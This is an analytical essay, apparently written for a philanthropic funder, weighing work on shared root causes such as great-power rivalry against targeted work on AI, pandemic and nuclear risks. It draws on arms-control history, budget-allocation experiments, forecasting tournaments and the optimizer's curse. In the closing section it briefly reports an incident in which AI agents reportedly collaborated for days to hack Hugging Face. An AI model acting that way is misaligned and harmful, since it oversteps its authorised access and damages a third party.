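New START was the last treaty limiting the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, those of the United States and Russia. Its expiry ended nearly half a century of such treaties, according to Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) says that President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep observing the main limits while the two sides worked out a new agreement. His administration wants a treaty that includes China, but no negotiations have begun.

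Arsenals have started to grow again, though slowly so far. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the nine nuclear states had about 9,745 warheads available for use in January, roughly 130 more than a year earlier.

On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. China has traditionally refused to discuss arms control until the other two make deep cuts, much as the Soviet Union wanted American bombs destroyed first in 1946. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) describes it as a hopeful sign that President Xi did not repeat this condition, but points out that the presidents' statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals. The next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov saw no grounds for expecting formal talks,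 either with the United States alone or among the three, as Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) reports.

The test ban is under strain too. The United States has accused Russia and China of secret low-yield tests, which they deny, and Trump has threatened to resume American testing. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports a United Nations warning that any new test could lead to another arms race. One accusation concerns a small seismic event in China in June 2020. The available data are inconclusive, and no country can demand an inspection of the site because the treaty is not in force.

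This year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was the third in a row to end without members agreeing on a closing document, though the treaty's obligations still apply. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) attributes the final breakdown to divisions over Iran.

Rivalry caused much of this damage. Washington broke off its talks on strategic stability with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine, and China dropped nuclear talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan. A funder who worked only on arms control would have seen years of progress stop because of disputes that did not begin with nuclear weapons. A break-even estimate should account for this risk of leaving the rivalry alone by assuming that treaties between rivals last for decades rather than forever.

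The damage is uneven, however. An agreement to limit arsenals needs two governments to keep renewing it, while the test ban's monitoring stations have kept working through the same disputes. The Arms Control Association says the stations perform better than the negotiators expected. It recommends that nuclear states add technical measures at their old test sites to show one another that they are doing nothing forbidden there. Experts outside government proposed the idea in 2005, when some states called it premature. A private funder could afford to design such measures, and the designs would still be useful if politicians were not ready to use them for another ten years.

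### What someone in 1500 or 1800 should have done

Several writers have used a much longer stretch of history to argue for general remedies. *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (Beckstead, 2013) contrasts work on specific challenges with "broad" work that improves humanity's ability to deal with whatever comes. Broad work only partly overlaps with upstream work. Better schools, for example, may help people handle many dangers without removing the cause of any of them.

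EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* collects three versions of the argument. Beckstead imagines someone in 1500 who reads about the telephone in a novel and wants people in the future to communicate well over long distances. Drafting telephone designs would be useless, because he knows nothing about electricity. He would do better to teach, or to defend science against its political and religious enemies. Gwern Branwen imagines an Englishman in 1500 who wants to prevent the end of humanity. Given the ideas of his time, he would study the Devil and the Apocalypse, but he would contribute more by investing in trade or making scientific discoveries.

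In *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, Tomasik (2013) thinks a generous person in 1800 who bet on one specific issue would almost certainly have picked the wrong one, but might have guessed correctly that peace, wisdom and institutions that benefit everyone would matter. He suspects that we are in a similar position.

The three recommend different things. Branwen wants growth and science. Tomasik leaves technology and growth off his list because they may speed up dangers as well as defences. Beckstead thinks growth is probably good, since richer societies tend to be more tolerant and cooperative, but he accepts that broad work can strengthen bad things too. History supports Tomasik's worry. Even the best-known broad success, the science that a patriotic Englishman might have encouraged in 1500, led to vaccines but also helped create risks that the funder now wants to reduce,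 such as hydrogen bombs and engineered viruses.

The date Tomasik chose, 1800, provides a counterexample to his claim about specific bets. Edward Jenner published his work on smallpox vaccination in 1798, and in 1801 he predicted that it would eventually wipe out the disease. Money spent on spreading the vaccine in 1800 would have saved lives immediately and helped end smallpox 177 years later. Peace was also an important goal, but it is hard to name anything a donor could have funded in 1800 that would have made the First World War less likely. Peace societies formed in New York and London soon afterward, and their members worked hard, but they did not prevent the war.

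This example also relies on hindsight. In 1800, people with a specific remedy that did not work far outnumbered those like Jenner, and a donor would have had to tell them apart. Tomasik allows that a specific target could be very valuable if someone could identify it with reasonable precision. Beckstead thought it unclear which approach was better, and wanted more study of targeted work because it might have outsized returns.

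Ord replies that the comparison with earlier centuries is misleading. According to an EA Forum summary, he argues that most existential risk today comes from technologies humans have developed only since about the middle of the twentieth century. A person in 1500 could do nothing specific about them, but people today know what a nuclear warhead is and how a laboratory might leak a virus, so targeted work should achieve far more now. Ord adds that broad work already gets much more money.

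For known dangers, Ord is right, and the ozone case shows how quickly an unknown danger can become a known one. Before 1974 no one could have campaigned against CFCs, because no one knew they were a threat. Thirteen years later, countries signed a treaty to limit them. But the specific work depended on earlier, broader work, because the scientists who found the Antarctic ozone hole used measurements that their colleagues had begun in the 1950s for general research.

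His reply is weaker for technologies that do not exist yet. In poppinfresh's model of great-power war, nearly all the risk comes through future weapons, so a funder who wants to control them is a little like Beckstead's reader in 1500. The likeness is limited because the model looks ahead only to 2100, not five centuries, and some future weapons will probably be more powerful versions of things that already exist. The vulnerable world hypothesis, that some future invention may by default devastate civilisation, raises the same difficulty. The argument from track record is a good reason to put some money into broad preparation if the funder expects most of the danger to come from surprises, but a poor reason to move money away from AI and engineered pandemics, which specialists can already study, if most of the danger comes from those.

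### How far a few cases can go

Suppose we count smallpox, ozone, the test bans and non-proliferation as successes, and the pact, the Baruch Plan and the manifesto as failures. If specific and general efforts were equally likely to succeed, all four successes would be specific efforts only one time in 35. In a random sample, that would be fairly strong evidence that specific efforts succeed more often, but writers choose these seven cases because they are famous.

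A different selection of cases would give a different result. Smallpox is the only human disease ever eradicated, while campaigns against hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria all fell short. The 1972 ban on biological weapons was a specific treaty, and the Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale. As for general remedies, France and Germany fought three wars between 1870 and 1945, and in 1951 they agreed with four neighbours to put their coal and steel under a joint authority, partly to make another war impossible. They have been at peace since. American troops and fear of the Soviet Union helped, but this looks closer to removing a rivalry than anything Kellogg or Baruch achieved.

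People also judge the two groups by different standards. The malaria campaign failed to eradicate the disease but eliminated it from a number of countries, and people count the lives it saved. They call an attempt to abolish war a failure if any large war follows, however many others it may have prevented. Suppose the Kellogg-Briand Pact had reduced the chance of a great-power war from 2% a year to 1.8%. Over a century, the expected number of wars would have fallen from about 2 to 1.8, and no historian could detect the difference. Yet on Ord's figures, a lasting 10% cut in the danger from great-power war would reduce existential risk this century by about 0.17 percentage points, as much as cutting the risk from AI by nearly 2%. Because small successes of general work are so hard to detect, the historical record probably understates them. The same difficulty makes useless programmes hard to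 criticize, because their supporters can always say that things would have been worse without them.

Survivorship also makes both approaches hard to evaluate. There has been no nuclear war in the 81 years since 1945, and supporters of arms control, deterrence and international institutions all take some credit. If the chance of such a war had been 1% every year, the world would still have had a 44% chance of avoiding one. If treaties had halved that annual risk, the chance would have been 67%. Survival is therefore only weak evidence that the treaties worked. Such evidence may be even weaker for the worst catastrophes, since nobody would be left to study the cases in which the safeguards failed.

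Rivals can reduce a shared danger while they are still rivals, as they did with smallpox and with fallout. Either example is enough to refute a universal claim to the contrary. But the seven cases don't show how much another $10 million would achieve, which is what the funder needs to know. Henderson's campaign had a cheap vaccine against a disease with no animal hosts and symptoms that any villager could recognise. A specific grant without those advantages could easily do less good than Eaton's gift to the scientists at Pugwash.

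## How people judge many risks at once

A funder with good estimates of every risk could still divide the money badly. Psychologists have tested how people make this kind of choice, and forecasting researchers have looked for errors in the estimates themselves. Some of these errors are evidence against ranking risks one by one, and others should make us wary of people who explain everything by one cause.

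### Dividing a budget among independent risks

In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked 2,072 Americans to imagine running an organisation that reduces existential risk. In each task, each participant divided $100 million among three projects, each aimed at a different disaster. The disasters were independent, and the goal was to minimise the chance that any of them would happen.

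Humanity has to survive all three, so its overall chance is the product of three separate chances:

chance of surviving everything = (*s*₁ + *a*₁*v*₁) × (*s*₂ + *a*₂*v*₂) × (*s*₃ + *a*₃*v*₃)

Here *s* is the chance of surviving a disaster if nobody spends anything on it, *v* is the share of the budget it gets, and *a* is how much the whole budget would add to that chance. Multiplying the chances of survival makes the worst risks surprisingly important. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one disaster and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% gives a 3.6% chance of surviving both (9% × 40%), while raising the 40% to 80% gives only 3.2% (4% × 80%).

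Elga and colleagues proved that the best allocation depends on each risk's ratio of *s* to *a*. Money should go first to the risk with the lowest ratio. Spending on that risk raises its ratio, and once it matches the next lowest, the two risks should share the remaining money.

| | Disaster A | Disaster B | Disaster C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival with no spending | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Increase if it gets the whole budget | 10 points | 20 points | 10 points |
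| Ratio of the two | 2 | 2.5 | 8 |
| Best share of the budget | 75% | 25% | 0% |

Money raises the chance of surviving risk B twice as fast as the chance of surviving risk A, but A should still get three times as much because humanity is so unlikely to survive it. This allocation raises the overall chance of survival from 8% to 12.1%, compared with 11% for an even split.

In the first experiment, 783 people each completed six tasks from a set of 120. They spread the money too evenly across the three projects in each task. Elga and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 when one project gets everything and about 1.1 when all three get the same amount. The best allocations had an average entropy of 0.83, compared with 1.03 for the participants' allocations.

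The participants gave more to risks that money could easily reduce, but they were much worse at giving more to the risks humanity was least likely to survive. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple rule in which people weigh these two considerations separately. Under this rule, participants would have needed to give almost four times as much weight to survival chances, but only about a quarter more weight to the effect of money, to match the best allocations.

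A second experiment tested whether people had simply found the ratio hard to calculate. This time, 797 new participants saw how much each project would raise the chance of avoiding a disaster, instead of how much it would lower the chance of the disaster. Another 492 also saw the factor by which the whole budget would multiply the chance of avoiding it. In the example above, the factors would be 1.5 for A, 1.4 for B and about 1.1 for C, which puts the projects in the right order. Neither change helped. Allocations correlated strongly with those in the first experiment, but their correlation with the best solution fell from 0.74 to 0.52 in both versions. The factors may have confused people, since 59% of those who saw them failed an attention check, compared with about 34% in the other versions.

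Elga and colleagues also report that average allocations did not differ between versions. Three shares that add up to 100% always average a third, so the averages could not have differed, and the correlations are better evidence.

When people give something to everything on a list, their allocation also depends on how the list divides the options. Elga and colleagues compare their result to earlier research on savers who spread their pensions too evenly among the funds on offer. A funder with the same habit might spend more on disease if the list had separate entries for natural and engineered pandemics. A single-root-cause framing would counter the habit by concentrating the money, though not necessarily in the right place.

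Elga and colleagues propose showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each labelled with how far it would reduce total risk. They did not test this format, but it would suit the dispute over root causes. One budget could pay for pandemic detection and another for talks between American and Chinese officials. An analyst would allow for any shared cause when calculating the totals, so the funder could compare the budgets without a theory of root causes. The analyst would still have to estimate how much the talks would achieve.

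### Whether this matters for smaller risks

The risks in these tasks were very large. In one published example, the three disasters had a 98%, 91% and 57% chance of happening, which left humanity less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving. When Elga posted the results on a forum, a reader objected that real risks are much smaller. If every risk is below about 10%, the chance of surviving each one is close to 100%, so multiplying by it changes little, and the funder can just add up the reductions in risk.

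Elga largely agreed. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small increase in the first chance is worth only 10% more than the same increase in the second. At 80% and 99%, the difference is about 24%. Uncertainty about how well a grant will work is usually far greater than that. But the difference still matters to pessimists. For someone who gives humanity a 10% chance of surviving AI and a 97% chance of surviving engineered pandemics, raising the first chance by one point is worth almost ten times as much as raising the second by one point.

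People make a similar mistake with smaller risks. In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, participants played 100 rounds, each with a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of "extinction", which wiped out their bonus and ended their earnings. Every £0.02 a player spent halved the risk in that round. Even at 2.5% a round, a player who never paid would have an 8% chance of surviving all 100 rounds.

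The first payment removes five percentage points from a 10% risk but only 1.25 from a 2.5% risk. With the same amount at stake in each, a sensible player would bring all the risks down to about the same level, which usually takes two more payments for the largest than for the smallest. Participants instead spent too much on small risks and too little on large ones, and went extinct more often than they would have with the best strategy. Unlike the funder, they chose how much to spend on one risk at a time, but the error was again in favour of the smaller risks.

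People handle risk better when they could lose something they already have. In *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task* (Maier, Harris and colleagues, 2024), 157 people each chose 100 times between a safe option worth half a penny on average and a risky one that paid 10p almost half the time but carried a 5% chance of extinction. For some players, extinction took away past earnings as well as future ones, and their choices were close to the best strategy. Others kept what they had already earned. They should have played safe for the first 56 rounds, while they still had a lot to gain by surviving, but by round 50 they were taking the risky option an estimated 47% of the time.

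*Decision making under extinction risk* reports later experiments in which people also neglected what they would lose by going extinct. A funder who made this mistake would undervalue remedies that protect later centuries, and lasting protection is the main advantage supporters claim for upstream work.

### Forecasters with one big idea

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts about politics from 284 experts and checked them against what happened. According to the Long Now Foundation (2007), conservatives did no better than liberals, and optimists no better than pessimists. Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that experts also did no better with more years of experience or when forecasting in their own field.

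How the experts reasoned did affect their accuracy. Tetlock borrows a distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many things. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he describes foxes as eclectic and wary of big ideas. The foxes' forecasts were better on average. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock explains that extra knowledge made the hedgehogs' forecasts worse because they used it selectively to justify more extreme predictions.

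A writer who explains arms races, climate change and unsafe AI by one cause resembles a hedgehog, but so does a specialist who thinks AI is the only danger worth working on. A fox can also believe in shared causes, as Founders Pledge seems to when it funds both backchannel diplomacy and biosecurity. Tetlock's finding is a reason to distrust anyone who applies one idea to everything with great confidence, but it isn't evidence about whether rivalry raises the risk of a pandemic.

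Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warn in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject because forecasters wait so long to learn whether they were right. The Forecasting Research Institute has since compared people's short-term accuracy with their long-term views. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to change one another's minds. Some were experts on these risks, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

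The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Participants who did well on these questions were no more or less worried about long-term risks than those who did badly. The superforecasters underestimated AI. They gave it a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI did reach that level by then. A forecaster who relied on one idea, that more computing power makes AI much more capable, would probably have beaten both groups on that question.

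Choosing priorities also differs from forecasting. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance to something that has a 5% chance will score badly. A funder might reasonably back an idea with a 5% chance of being right if few others will pay for it and success would be valuable enough. Still, Tetlock's results suggest that the funder could usefully ask people with a root-cause theory for short-term predictions that would count against the theory if they failed. For example, someone who thinks rivalry with China makes American AI companies careless could predict that these companies will spend less time testing their models after a Chinese company releases a strong one.

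### People who worry about everything

The tournament's median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* adds that people who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates of biological and nuclear risk.

Some of that pattern may reflect a shared cause, since AI could help terrorists design viruses, and anyone who expects rapid progress in AI has reason to worry about both. But a good part of the correlation probably comes from a general tendency towards pessimism or optimism, because it extends to risks that AI doesn't cause. The tournament also asked about asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural events that might kill more than a tenth of humanity. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*,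 found that the third of participants most worried about AI put the chance of such a disaster by 2100 at 0.14%, while the least worried third put it at 0.01%.

The correlation might also reflect a belief about the world and not just a gloomy temperament. The number of people a volcano kills depends on how well governments and food supplies hold up afterwards, so someone who thinks civilisation is fragile has a reason to give higher estimates for every disaster. Either way, the correlation is between people's opinions, which can rise and fall together even if the risks themselves are independent. The surveys in which experts name links between risks could have the same problem.

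Clancy suspects that the worried participants are wrong, partly because people who are too pessimistic about catastrophes may be more likely to become experts on them. The tournament also asked participants to predict one another's answers. The fifth of experts who did this best put the risk of extinction at 1.1%, compared with 32% for the fifth who did it worst. The best predictors may have understood the opposing arguments better, but predicting other people's answers well doesn't make their own estimates right. Clancy also wrote before later results showed no connection between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risk.

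General pessimism affects an analyst's estimates more than their priorities. If one analyst puts three risks at 10%, 3% and 1%, and another puts them at 1%, 0.3% and 0.1%, they disagree about how much the world should spend on survival, but they rank the risks in the same order and have the same break-even point between upstream and direct work. If a funder took an estimate for AI from a pessimist and one for pandemics from an optimist, the ranking would partly reflect the difference in temperament, so it is safer to ask the same people about every risk.

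Even then, different groups can disagree about the order. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction by 2100. Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war at about 3% of that from engineered pandemics. Argument doesn't seem to settle such differences. Few participants in the tournament changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this is what one would expect of people who look for evidence that confirms their views. In a later project, Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people worried about AI and people who weren't were about 20 percentage points apart. The answer to one of the most important short-term questions dividing them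 was expected to close the gap by only about one point.

### Why the top risk is probably overestimated

Rankings have a statistical problem that doesn't depend on anyone's outlook. An option usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because someone overestimated it. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that the top option therefore tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased. In their simplest case, quoted in EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth exactly zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate then averages 0.85, all of it error. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to*, fixed a mistake in their simulation and still found that the overestimate shrinks when the true values are further apart, because errors are then less likely to change which option ranks first.

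Estimates of existential risk contain huge errors, so the curse could be severe. In the blog post *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, titotal (2026) simulated a researcher ranking 100 threats. Most had a true probability of less than one in a million, and the researcher's estimates were often wrong by a factor of 100 or more. The top estimate was typically about 60,000 times too high, compared with about 1,000 times when there were only ten threats.

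These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. One reader complained that titotal had given the errors a much wider range than the true risks, which almost guarantees the result. titotal then tried smaller errors and a wider range of risks, and the top estimate was still typically more than 100 times too high. Another reader pointed out that the simulation nearly rules out large risks. With titotal's original settings, there is only about a one in 1,000 chance that any of the 100 threats is truly above 1%. The simulated researcher also never learns anything, whereas people have studied AI from several directions and seen many of its capabilities develop.

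titotal's headline figure is also a median, and a funder should care more about the average. In the original model, a threat estimated at 5% has a median true risk of less than one in two million, but its average true risk is about one in 40,000, because once in a while it really is dangerous. That is still a tiny fraction of 5%.

People can overestimate the top risk and still be right to rank it first. If all the estimates are equally uncertain, the top-ranked threat is still the best guess for the most dangerous one, as one reply to titotal observed. The order can change when some estimates are much less certain than others. In another of titotal's simulations, half the threats were speculative and had larger errors. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one, but the well-understood one was actually about four times as dangerous as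 the speculative one. titotal compares this result with Ord's estimates, which put AI at 100 times the risk of nuclear war.

Smith and Winkler propose moving each estimate towards the typical value, and moving more uncertain estimates further. Suppose that grants average 10 on some scale of value, with a standard deviation of 5. The funder scores pandemic detection at 16, with a standard error of 2, and talks between American and Chinese officials at 20, with a standard error of 10. After the adjustment, detection scores about 15 and the talks 12, so detection becomes the better grant.

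The curse is a good reason not to trust a raw ranking of risks, but it doesn't favour root causes. Someone who considers a dozen possible root causes and picks the one that seems to explain the most is also ranking, and will probably overestimate the winner. An estimate for a shared cause does have the advantage of adding up effects on several risks, so its errors partly cancel if they are independent, but not if they all come from the same pessimistic outlook. The funder also has to guess how much a grant would weaken the cause, which is usually harder than guessing what a laboratory would detect, so a proper correction will often cut the score of work on root causes more.

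### Testing the framing itself

None of these experiments tested whether a single-root-cause framing improves people's choices, and if anyone has run such a test, it isn't well known. Elga and colleagues told their participants that the risks were independent, and they suggest that future studies could explain how the risks are causally connected. *Stage 1 Registered Report* describes a planned study that comes closer. It would compare how people deal with extinction risk alone and in a group where each member can benefit from the others' sacrifices. If people took more risks in groups, that would support the view that competition and failed cooperation are dangerous, but it wouldn't show whether the next dollar should be spent on addressing them.

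Elga and colleagues' task could be adapted to test the framing. Participants would see risks of 10%, 3% and 1%, then choose between funding a project that cuts the largest by a tenth, to 9%, and one that reduces rivalry and so cuts all three. In half the tasks, the rivalry project would cut each risk by 8%, removing about 1.1 percentage points in total and making it the better choice. In the other half, it would cut each by 5%, removing only 0.7 points.

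All participants would see these effects on each risk. One group would see nothing else, another would also see a diagram of how rivalry contributes to all three risks, and a third would see the diagram and a short essay calling rivalry the root cause of the danger. The experimenters would compare how much total risk each group removed. The diagram might well help, because people who look at one risk at a time could overlook a project that reduces each one slightly. If the essay made people choose the rivalry project more often in both kinds of task, it would have changed their priorities without improving their judgement.

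Repeating the experiment with professional grantmakers would be worthwhile, because they may have learned to avoid some of these errors or may be more attached to a theory. Some of them should choose between complete budgets, each labelled with its total risk. If this group did equally well with and without the essay, a funder could get most of the benefit of thinking about shared causes from a spreadsheet that shows each budget's total risk.

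## How rankings and budgets change with the framing

Perhaps the most explicit published score for the metacrisis comes from Diego, a fictional AI safety researcher who argues with his manager Amina about root causes. He gives it ten out of ten for scale, nine for neglectedness and two for tractability. In real organisations, the initial framing affects which problems are even considered when dividing money and staff.

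### What Diego's scores leave open

Diego gives the metacrisis a two for tractability but doesn't say how much each point represents. If the scores are proportional, the metacrisis is a fifth as tractable as a problem that scores ten. On the 80,000 Hours scale, where every two points represent a factor of ten, it is 10,000 times less tractable.

Diego thinks about a tenth as many people work explicitly on the metacrisis as on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. On Ord's 2020 estimates, AI accounts for 10 of the roughly 17 percentage points of existential risk this century, so removing all the risk would do about 1.7 times as much good as removing AI's share. If both figures are right and the two problems are equally tractable, an extra person does about 17 times as much good working on the metacrisis as on AI alignment.

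| How much less tractable the metacrisis is | Where an extra person does more good |
|---|---|
| 10 times | The metacrisis, by a factor of 1.7 |
| 17 times | Equal |
| 100 times | AI alignment, by a factor of 6 |
| 1,000 times | AI alignment, by a factor of 60 |

Tractability may well vary by a factor of 100 to 1,000 among the problems people choose to analyse, so none of these rows is far-fetched. The metacrisis could rank just above AI alignment or far below it, and Diego and Amina cannot narrow the range. Diego asks whether the metacrisis is more or less tractable than wild animal suffering, and neither knows. Amina once roughly calculated that deep social change was intractable, but she admits she invented the inputs.

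### Who counts as working on the problem

The factor of 17 is also suspect, because Diego combines every risk when he measures the scale of his problem but counts only the groups that use his label as working on it. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, so Diego's ratio implies that about 100 work on the metacrisis. Yet 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* counts thousands of people in governments, think tanks and universities who work on preventing war between great powers, and rivalry is only one of the problems that Diego traces to an immature culture. Climate negotiators, weapons inspectors and teachers of ethics work on other parts of the metacrisis.

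If the true number of workers is 100,000, a thousandfold increase, the neglectedness score on the 80,000 Hours scale falls by six points, from nine to three.

That doesn't automatically make the metacrisis a worse investment, because doubling the work of 100,000 people would achieve far more than doubling the work of 100. Suppose the larger doubling would solve 10% of the problem and every extra person helps equally. Then adding 100 people would solve 0.01%. Diego can use either count, but if he uses the smaller one, he has to use 0.01% with it, not 10%. If doubling the work on AI alignment would solve 10% of that problem, the metacrisis is 1,000 times less tractable and belongs in the bottom row of the table.

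Diego could answer that his hundred people do something the others don't, such as working out which beliefs make arms races more likely. If so, the small count is fair. But he should then reduce the scale to the risk that this research could remove, which is surely much less than the total.

Other supporters make the same mistake. The forum post *Why are we not talking more about the metacrisis perspective* calls trust an almost totally neglected problem that holds back work on inequality, nuclear proliferation, climate change and AI safety. But courts, auditors and nuclear inspectors all exist so that people can deal with others they would not otherwise trust, even though few organisations describe their purpose as "trust". A particular tool, such as a way for rival countries to check each other's AI projects without revealing secrets, might still be neglected, but its scale would be only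 the risk it could reduce, which would not include inequality.

People who rank risks separately have trouble with boundaries too. 80,000 Hours' *Our list of the most pressing world problems* says that fewer than 10,000 people work on reducing the risks from AI, which could be up to ten times the number working on alignment and control. Choosing the wider definition could therefore lower AI's neglectedness score by two points. 80,000 Hours also says that preventing engineered pandemics gets $1 billion to $2 billion a year, about one 500th of what climate change gets. A climate total that large probably includes commercial investment in projects such as wind farms. Counting pandemic spending as broadly would include some of the money that goes to hospitals and vaccine companies.

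### The money that broad work already gets

Ord compares budgets to argue for targeted work. According to the EA Forum, he says that broad work, such as education, gets tens of thousands of times more money than work aimed at particular existential risks. He concludes that people should favour targeted work even if they disagree, within reason, about the merits of the two.

The difference in funding is large enough to outweigh most other considerations. Suppose broad work gets 20,000 times as much money as targeted work, and each doubling of either budget removes a fixed amount of risk. An extra dollar is equally useful in both only if doubling the broad budget removes 20,000 times as much risk as doubling the targeted one. If doubling the targeted budget would remove even 1% of existential risk, doubling the broad budget would have to remove 200 times as much risk as exists. An extra dollar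 for broad work can be as useful only if doubling the targeted budget would remove less than 0.005% of the risk.

Spending on targeted work has grown since Ord wrote. Coefficient Giving, a large American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, describes its own growth in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and security, including training new people | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
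| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

If all targeted spending had grown sixfold, a ratio of 20,000 would have fallen to about 3,300. Ord's argument would survive that easily.

The argument is weaker against narrow pieces of upstream work, because the average for a whole field can hide neglected areas. Governments spend billions of dollars on diplomacy, but philanthropists give very little to backchannel talks. Someone who proposes to fund those talks has to estimate what they would add to the work foreign ministries already do, rather than defend the value of the average dollar those ministries spend.

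### One shared factor, traced step by step

An analyst can choose one named factor and trace how it might lead to catastrophe, which is a middle course between blaming one cause for everything and treating each risk alone. The researcher Stephen Clare, writing under the forum name poppinfresh, does this in a model of great-power war that covers the United States, China, India and Russia and has three categories.

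| Category | Path to catastrophe | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tension without war | Countries cooperate less on other dangers, or develop new weapons faster | None, because the effect is too uncertain |
| The war itself | Nuclear winter | About a 5% chance that a large nuclear exchange causes a severe one |
| The war itself | Weapons not yet invented | Over 99% of the total risk in the model |
| After the war | The winner imposes a permanent worldwide dictatorship | 1 in 10,000 if there is a war |
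| After the war | A second disaster kills the weakened survivors | About 1 in 10,000 if there is a war |

Anyone who disagrees with Clare can see which number to change. The figure for dictatorship, for example, multiplies a 1% chance that a war leads to a worldwide totalitarian government by a 1% chance that such a government could never fall. Someone who thinks surveillance makes tyranny much more durable could raise the second number to 20%, which would make this path 20 times as likely but still a small part of the total.

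Clare concentrates on new weapons because past wars have come nowhere near ending humanity. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's people, so a war would have to be more than 30 times as severe to kill everyone. But weapons can improve in sudden jumps. He cites a historian's rough estimate that Western countries' capacity to make war grew fiftyfold in the twentieth century, mostly because of new inventions.

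Although he starts from a shared factor, his priorities are close to those of risk-by-risk analysis. He recommends separate studies of each possible superweapon, and thinks a key question is how much of the danger from war comes from military AI. One reader added a recommendation too specific to follow from a general complaint about rivalry: if most of the danger lies in future weapons, efforts to prevent war should concentrate on the countries most likely to invent them. That would make Russia's old arsenal less important, and might bring in smaller countries such as Britain, France and Israel.

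The model also shows how a measure meant to reduce tension could do harm. If a government that cares about the long-term future cuts its military budget to calm its rivals, war becomes less likely, but a worse government becomes more likely to win any war that does happen. Clare compares this to the 1930s, when British and American rearmament could have been right even if it made war more likely. Permanent dictatorship is so improbable in his model that this effect hardly changes the result, but a funder who thought it more probable would have to weigh it.

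In his later profile of great power conflict for 80,000 Hours, Clare puts the chance of such a war before 2050 at about one in three, and the chance that war directly causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at 0.05% to 2%. Suppose we use Ord's figure of 10% for AI and ignore the other effects of great power tension. To reduce existential risk as much as AI safety work does, work to prevent war would then need to achieve a proportional reduction five times as large at the top of Clare's range, and 200 times as large at the bottom.

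He writes that working directly on AI, bioweapons or nuclear weapons may do more good than working on war, even though his article recommends working on war. Reducing the risk of war seems very hard, he says, and the problem is less neglected than others on the list. He still sees gaps. Few people understand both international politics and the risks of advanced AI, for example, and governments need better ways to manage a crisis quickly. The funder's talks between American and Chinese officials would address both gaps if they dealt with AI accidents.

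### If dangerous AI arrives first

Amina's main objection to Diego is that changing a culture takes decades, and she expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, within a few years.

The evidence has moved toward her view. METR, which tests AI systems, reported that the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, 2026). In March 2025 the best systems could do tasks that take a skilled person about an hour, and public models can now do some that take 27 hours. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that for several years he half expected progress to slow, and that people who predicted AGI soon have been much more accurate than he was.

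Estimates of AI's danger are less settled than estimates of its speed. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI about a 0.4% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. Ord's figure of 10% covers a broader set of outcomes than extinction. Fast progress leaves less time to prepare, but it doesn't show which estimate is right, because AI could arrive soon and turn out to be safe. Some bad behaviour has already occurred. Coefficient Giving mentions an incident in which OpenAI's agents worked together for several days to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

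Short timelines count heavily against slow remedies, though they don't rule them out. Suppose a cultural programme would need 15 years to have any effect, and the funder thinks there is an 80% chance that advanced AI will arrive sooner and determine the outcome. The programme's expected value then falls to a fifth. If it would have done ten times as much good as AI safety work given enough time, it is still twice as good. If the chance were 95%, it would be only half as good. The fivefold reduction in the 80% case is smaller than the uncertainty about tractability, so timelines are probably not the main reason to reject Diego's proposal.

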